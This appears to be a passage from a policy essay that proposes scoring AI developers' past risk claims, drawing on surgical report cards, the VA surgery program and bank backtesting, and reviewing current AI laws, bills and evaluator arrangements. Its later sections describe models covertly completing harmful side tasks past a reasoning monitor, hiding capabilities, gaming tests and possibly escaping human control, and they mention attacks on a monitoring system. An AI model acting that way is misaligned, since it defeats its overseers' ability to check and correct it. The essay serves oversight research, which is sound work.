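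This is strong evidence of harm in the first few years, but it depends on the assumption that nothing else changed in New York and Pennsylvania then. Dranove and colleagues also caution that the long-run effects could be better, for example if weak surgeons left the field. The Medicare study whose results favored New York found no sign that high-risk patients there had less access to surgery than before or had to go to other states for it.

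In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said that because of report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes another survey, in which 66% of New York surgeons said they would be less likely to accept a high-risk bypass patient than a patient with a torn aorta who was equally likely to die. The state did not publish results for torn aorta surgery, which suggests that public reporting contributed to the surgeons' reluctance.

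Some states responded by leaving the sickest patients out of the scores. Leivaditis and colleagues report that surgeons and cardiologists became less reluctant to treat people in cardiogenic shock, when the heart can't pump enough blood after a heart attack, once the scores excluded those patients. But then nobody outside the hospital sees how well it treats them.

#### Who used the scores

Patients seem to have made little use of the reports, though the evidence is mixed. The share of New York's bypass patients who went to hospitals with significantly high death rates was 8.7% in 1989 and 9.5% in 1993. MDedge describes a 2006 study by Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein that found no effect on hospitals' market share, but found that surgeons with poor grades were more likely to retire or stop practicing. Other researchers have found that highly rated hospitals and doctors gained patients.

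Patients would have struggled to work out the death rates themselves. By 2016, five states published results for individual heart surgeons. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* compared those results with patients' online reviews of 590 surgeons and found almost no correlation. The reviews averaged 4.4 out of 5.

Regulators could act on reported death rates even if patients didn't. Massachusetts made reporting compulsory in 2002, although outcomes there had improved without it. Its reports later identified two hospitals with unusually high death rates. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* says that one of them appeared on the list for several years in a row and had to suspend its heart surgery program temporarily.

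### The veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) also began scoring its surgeons under outside pressure, but kept the results confidential. In 1984 Fred Schulte, a Florida reporter, asked the VA for data on deaths and complications from its heart surgery, and the VA refused. RCFP's *Court protects VA cardiac surgery morbidity statistics* (1996) reports that Congress changed the law in 1985 to make the VA's combined figures public, except where they would identify a patient or employee. Schulte kept suing for the death rates of hospitals with only one heart surgery team, but lost in 1996 because the figures would have identified each team's head surgeon.

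In December 1985 Congress also ordered the VA to compare deaths and complications for each type of operation with the national standard, allowing for differences between patients. According to the American College of Surgeons' *History* of the program, there was no national standard. Stremple and colleagues tried to create one from 830,000 hospital discharge records. They found no significant difference between VA and private hospitals for 105 of 113 kinds of surgery. The VA was worse in five and better in three.

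Discharge records contain limited information about how sick patients were before surgery, so the VA started collecting its own data. Between 1991 and 1993, a nurse at each of 44 hospitals recorded patients' condition beforehand and their outcomes for more than 117,000 major operations. The VA used this data to build its risk adjustment, and in 1994 it made the program permanent in all its surgical hospitals.

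Relias Media's *VA may open surgical outcomes database* reports that hospitals captured about 70% of the data when they decided for themselves how much effort to put into collecting it, and 99% after the VA required a full-time nurse at each one. This cost about $32 per operation. Shukri Khuri, the surgeon who led the program, said that without risk adjustment the VA would have had about a 60% chance of mislabeling a hospital as unusually good or bad.

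Hospitals with more deaths than expected got help finding the cause, sometimes including a visit from outsiders. The VA also asked the best hospitals what they did differently and passed on the answers. The individual results remain confidential and privileged by law.

U.S. Medicine's *Findings Call Into Question the Push for More Outside Veteran Care* reports that the VA's death rate within 30 days of major surgery fell from 3.1% in 1991 to 2.3% in 2000 and has since fallen to about 1%. The American College of Surgeons, which has an interest in the matter because it sells a version of the program to private hospitals, puts the fall from 1991 to 2006 at 47%. There was no comparison group, and the Massachusetts figures show how much surgery could improve without any such program. The VA's results are therefore encouraging but don't prove that confidential scoring works.

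#### Public or confidential?

Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) concludes from two studies that only public report cards improve quality and lead doctors to select their patients. On this view, surgeons' fear for their reputations motivates them both to improve and to turn patients away.

The VA is a partial exception because it held its surgeons accountable without making their scores public. It ran all the hospitals where they worked, compared them and could send a team to any that did badly. Khuri and colleagues list the surgeons' support among the main reasons for the program's success, and that support might have been hard to keep if newspapers had printed their names. New York's surgeons worked for many separate hospitals, so the state had less power to follow up in private.

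Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to check the scorer. A reader of New York's reports could ask why one hospital's rate was twice another's, but Schulte couldn't do the same for VA hospitals. The 1985 law was a compromise that let the public see the VA's overall results but protected individual surgeons.

### What the schemes needed

The three schemes solved similar practical problems in different ways:

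| | Bank backtest | New York's reports | VA program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory data | A condition of using the bank's own model | State register covering every hospital that does bypass surgery | A full-time nurse at every surgical hospital |
| Consequence | A set rise in the capital requirement | Publication of results | Review and help for hospitals with high death rates |
| Adjustment for difficulty | Riskier holdings should produce a higher value at risk | Expected deaths | Expected deaths |
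| Check on manipulation | Two sets of profits and losses; missing days count as breaches | Comparison with discharge records; yearly audits | Trained nurses; outside reviewers who re-enter a sample of records |

Compulsion mattered most at the start. The heart specialists' vote in New York shows that doctors will try to withhold data once results are reported by name, and the state kept its program going only because it could both demand the data and negotiate how to use them. Compulsion also meant that no surgeon had to publish alone, as Codman had.

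The consequences of a poor score are clearest for banks. A bank with six breaches can look up its new multiplier, which leaves less to negotiate after a bad year. The effect of a poor surgical score depended more on how newspapers, hospitals and colleagues reacted. Surgeons who couldn't predict that reaction had more reason to avoid anything that might provoke it. New York's first news reports made this worse by ranking hospitals on differences of a few tenths of a percentage point, which were too small to mean anything.

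Manipulation was hardest to prevent when it involved no false data. An auditor who compares New York's register with medical records can find a death that a hospital left out, but a patient whom every surgeon declined is not in the register. Dranove and colleagues therefore suggest scoring hospitals on everyone who arrives with a particular illness, such as a heart attack, instead of those who have a particular operation. A hospital can't improve that score by declining to operate on a patient, because the patient is still included in it.

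Dranove and colleagues found no solid evidence that doctors had become more selective in California and Wisconsin, which already reported deaths for individual illnesses during the study period. But those reports used less detailed records, and Dranove and colleagues doubted that many doctors had paid attention to the reports.

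## Which designs could work for AI safety claims

Doctors could ignore the reports in Wisconsin and California because little depended on them, and an AI developer could ignore its scores for the same reason. The schemes that changed how people worked usually shared several features. Someone recorded the claims and fixed the test for judging them in advance, and an independent scorer could see the evidence. A law or a regulator required the results, a bad score had a consequence, and the scoring allowed for difficult cases. Current AI rules have some of these features, but none requires anyone to compare a developer's old risk claims with what happened.

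### Laws already passed

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to make developers write and publish safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this approach as an emerging consensus. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest toward requiring forecasts. The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions.

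Those estimates would be easy to score, but the Code doesn't require anyone to do it. At least once a year, signatories review whether their frameworks are adequate and whether they have followed them, but they don't have to review how earlier estimates turned out. They send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office but only have to publish summaries, and only where publication would help assess or reduce a risk. The AI Office could therefore start scoring the estimates now, but the public mostly could not.

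The Code also requires a risk assessment before release and a report after any serious incident, within two to 15 days depending on the harm. One provision links the two by requiring a developer to update its report on a model if an incident or near miss undermines its reasons for calling a risk acceptable. This produces a new claim about the risk, but no judgment of whether the earlier claim was accurate.

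California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must disclose how far outsiders took part in the assessment, but they don't have to involve any. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on these incidents. The law requires the report to combine the incidents and keep them anonymous, so readers won't be able to match an incident to the claims of the developer responsible.

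Two smaller provisions of SB 53 would help a scorer. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer would therefore have a defense if an honest forecast turned out wrong, which removes one excuse for not making forecasts. The penalties are at most $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

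New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. From January 2027, it too will require published risk assessments and incident reports, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but it does not require anyone to compare the reports with the assessments. The act puts a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services. Because that department regulates banks and insurers, it is a natural place to propose backtesting developers' claims.

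### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three federal proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026 (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The original bill would have required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) writes that what appears to be the same bill would also require incident reports. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte.

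*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version of FRONTIER with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models and could block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government safety standards. FRONTIER sets no binding federal standards, and both it and MONITOR would leave the testing to independent verification organizations.

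All three bills therefore involve some kind of risk assessment. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills on testing, approval and liability, but mention neither incident reports nor any check on a developer's earlier claims. SAFE would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. A court hearing such a case might compare the developer's claims with what happened, but only after someone had been harmed.

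These bills would give a risk assessment a much clearer consequence than the state laws do, because the government could stop a release. They would also make the regulator a source of risk claims, since approving a model implies that it is safe enough. If a model later showed an ability that evaluators had ruled out, the regulator would have a reason to avoid reviewing the assessment, because a review could call its own approval into question. Any of the three bills could easily include a duty like the one on Britain's budget forecasters, who must assess their past forecasts every year.

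*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the technology policy research group FPF, describes an earlier House draft that would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, so the duties in California and New York would remain in force. Even if Congress passed SAFE, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The White House has moved faster, and its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

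### Arrangements that depend on the developer

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can call for an outside review of a risk report. Its members have no financial stake in the company and choose most of its board, so managers would find such a request hard to refuse. But the Trust does not have to use this power, and it did not use it for the August report. A review of a new report also might not check whether the previous one was accurate. The Trust could change that with little extra effort by asking the reviewer to grade the previous report's claims first.

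METR has better access to Anthropic than any other outside evaluator is known to have had. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team the kind of access that employees have, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. By contrast, METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

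The right to publish is still in dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This precaution is reasonable, but it would make it harder for the same people to score several developers by the same standard. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, adds that Anthropic admitted to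 approving new evaluators' reports.

Evaluators also need money. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though it gets extensive free access to their models. Anthropic pays its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

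Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that donations don't make METR independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The objection is fair, but METR found in November that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold, which shows that an evaluator without legal authority can still publish unwelcome conclusions.

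#### The auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal system, in which auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety claims and practices. Its lead author works at an institute that promotes such audits. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice.

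Audit findings would also state their assumptions and lapse when those stop being true. A finding that Anthropic's biological filters made its models safe would have lapsed, but only once someone discovered that contractors were working without them. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", like the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, and public studies of how good the audits are. They hope that auditing standards will improve in light of real outcomes, but none of their eight principles covers scoring old claims.

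Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk about auditing. In her view, companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, partly so that other scientists can judge their work. This would also help with scoring, which requires the same evidence. But companies could start writing more precise claims before the science matures.

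The table compares the main designs. It leaves out how hard a claim was to get right, because none of the designs adjusts for it.

| | EU Code | California and New York | Federal bills | METR inside Anthropic | Auditing proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims recorded in advance | Yes, including forecasts of the next risk tier | Frameworks and risk summaries | Evaluations of advanced models | Anthropic's risk reports | The company's own safety claims |
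| Fixed criterion | "Measurable" tiers, but no rule for grading forecasts | Thresholds the developer chooses | Government standards in SAFE; none binding in FRONTIER | Thresholds Anthropic chooses | Auditors can set their own |
| Independent scorer with access | AI Office; outside evaluators for many new models | Not required | Government evaluators or independent verifiers | Yes, while Anthropic agrees | Yes |
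| Duty to publish | Summaries, in some cases | Yes, with redactions | Transparency reports in the original FRONTIER bill | By agreement, with redactions | Public summaries |
| Consequence | Fines for breaking the rules, not for poor forecasts | Fines for breaking the rules, not for poor forecasts | The government can block a model | None fixed | Pressure from insurers and government buyers |

### A claim written so that someone could score it

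In the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning roughly that they could not do much harm without leaving signs in their written reasoning or their actions. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims about misalignment would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz thought the claim was probably true for now but complained that the report did not define "covert".

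A version that someone could score might look like this. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On July 15, 2026, no model covered by the report had strong covert capabilities |
| Stated probability | 10% that the claim is false under the criterion below |
| Test | The model does an ordinary research or programming job while secretly trying to complete a harmful side task. A monitor reads its reasoning and actions. The monitor may raise false alarms in at most 1% of honest runs |
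| Resolution criterion | The claim is false if any covered model completes the side task unnoticed in at least 20% of 400 attempts |
| Evidence | Saved copies of the models, full transcripts and reports of relevant incidents |
| Deadline | February 14, 2027, six months after publication |
| Scorer | An outside evaluator, which writes the tasks and keeps them secret until the deadline |
| Score | The Brier score, compared with that of outsiders who forecast the same result in August |

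The 20% figure is partly arbitrary, but fixing it in August would stop people from arguing in February about what "strong" meant. With 400 independent attempts, a model whose true success rate is 15% would reach 20% by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 tests.

The evaluator would have to make sure the model was trying. Anthropic admitted it might be wrong about covert capabilities, and a model good at hiding things might also hide this ability. The evaluator should therefore be allowed to train a copy of the model on similar tasks, up to a limit set in advance.

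Testing saved copies also deals with the complaint that developers replace models too quickly for anyone to grade them. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep a copy of every model it releases or uses heavily inside the company. An evaluator could therefore test July's models in February, even if Anthropic had stopped using them. Six months without an incident would not count as evidence for the claim. After an incident, the evaluator could add a similar task to the tests if the record had allowed this from the start.

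Evaluators have already done this kind of work. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. METR also read the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not passed an autonomy threshold (METR, 2025). It had Anthropic confirm some key assumptions on a checklist but could not publish the answers.

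#### What the score would show

Anthropic's 10% forecast would score 0.01 if the claim held up and 0.81 if it failed. Outsiders who had said 25% would score about 0.06 or 0.56. A developer would need to record many such claims for a fair comparison.

Suppose a company made 30 claims in each of two reports a year and gave each claim a 10% chance of failing. If those estimates were right, it should expect about six failures a year and would have 12 or more less than 2% of the time. If its claims failed 20% of the time, it would have 12 or more in slightly over half of years. A year's record could expose serious overconfidence, but would often miss it. These figures assume that the claims fail independently. Claims about the same model often depend on one another, as Anthropic's do on this one, so the real test would be weaker.

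### How developers might respond

The simplest way for developers to avoid being scored is to say less. A voluntary scheme can't stop them, but a regulator could require every developer to answer the same questions with probabilities. The EU Code already does something similar when it asks for dates. Developers might also avoid looking for dangers they would have to disclose. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* reports that METR itself has acknowledged this problem. The best remedy is a right for outsiders to run their own tests, as government evaluators would under SAFE, because they could find dangers the developer chose not to look for.

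A developer could also fill its record with easy claims, such as that a small, old model cannot design a weapon. Comparing its score with outside forecasters' scores on the same claims would help, because the forecasters would do just as well on the easy ones and the developer would gain nothing by including them. The evaluator could also choose which of the risk report's supporting claims to score, to prevent the developer from avoiding hard claims in the way that some surgeons avoided the sickest patients.

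Understated confidence is harder to prevent. If claims really fail 10% of the time, a developer that says 30% should expect a worse Brier score, 0.13 instead of 0.09. It might accept that because a failed claim is less embarrassing if it had warned of the risk. A regulator could discourage excessive caution, as capital rules do for banks, by requiring extra monitoring of any model that the developer gives more than a 5% chance of failing a test. The developer would then be tempted to understate the risk, so the regulator would also need to penalize a run of unexpected failures. Banks' experience suggests that the two penalties would be hard to set correctly.

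The consequences of crossing a threshold also have to stay fixed. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of 13 developers' frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's, for example, allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. A developer could therefore admit that its model had crossed a threshold and still avoid much of the burden of the promised safeguards. A developer's promise can't prevent this, but a regulator can by setting the consequences itself.

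Evaluators will depend on developers' goodwill unless they have a legal right of access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for good relationships with companies affected the project's design, including a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without an announcement. SAFE's government evaluators would not need to offer such an option, but they would have to answer to politicians. A fee on all large developers could instead pay for independent evaluators, if the law also gave those evaluators access and stopped developers from choosing among them.

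No design fully solves the problem of secret evidence. METR (2026) already assesses how much Anthropic has redacted and whether it agrees with Anthropic's stated reasons. An auditor of auditors could also check the hidden material, but the public would still have to trust that auditor.

The tests might also be poor guides to danger. Cotra points out that there are no established methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that training may only teach models to do well on the tests. A developer could then forecast 60 test results accurately and still be wrong about how its models behave outside the tests. Some of the recorded claims should therefore be about real use, such as whether a safeguard will fail before a certain date, even though these claims will usually take longer to settle.
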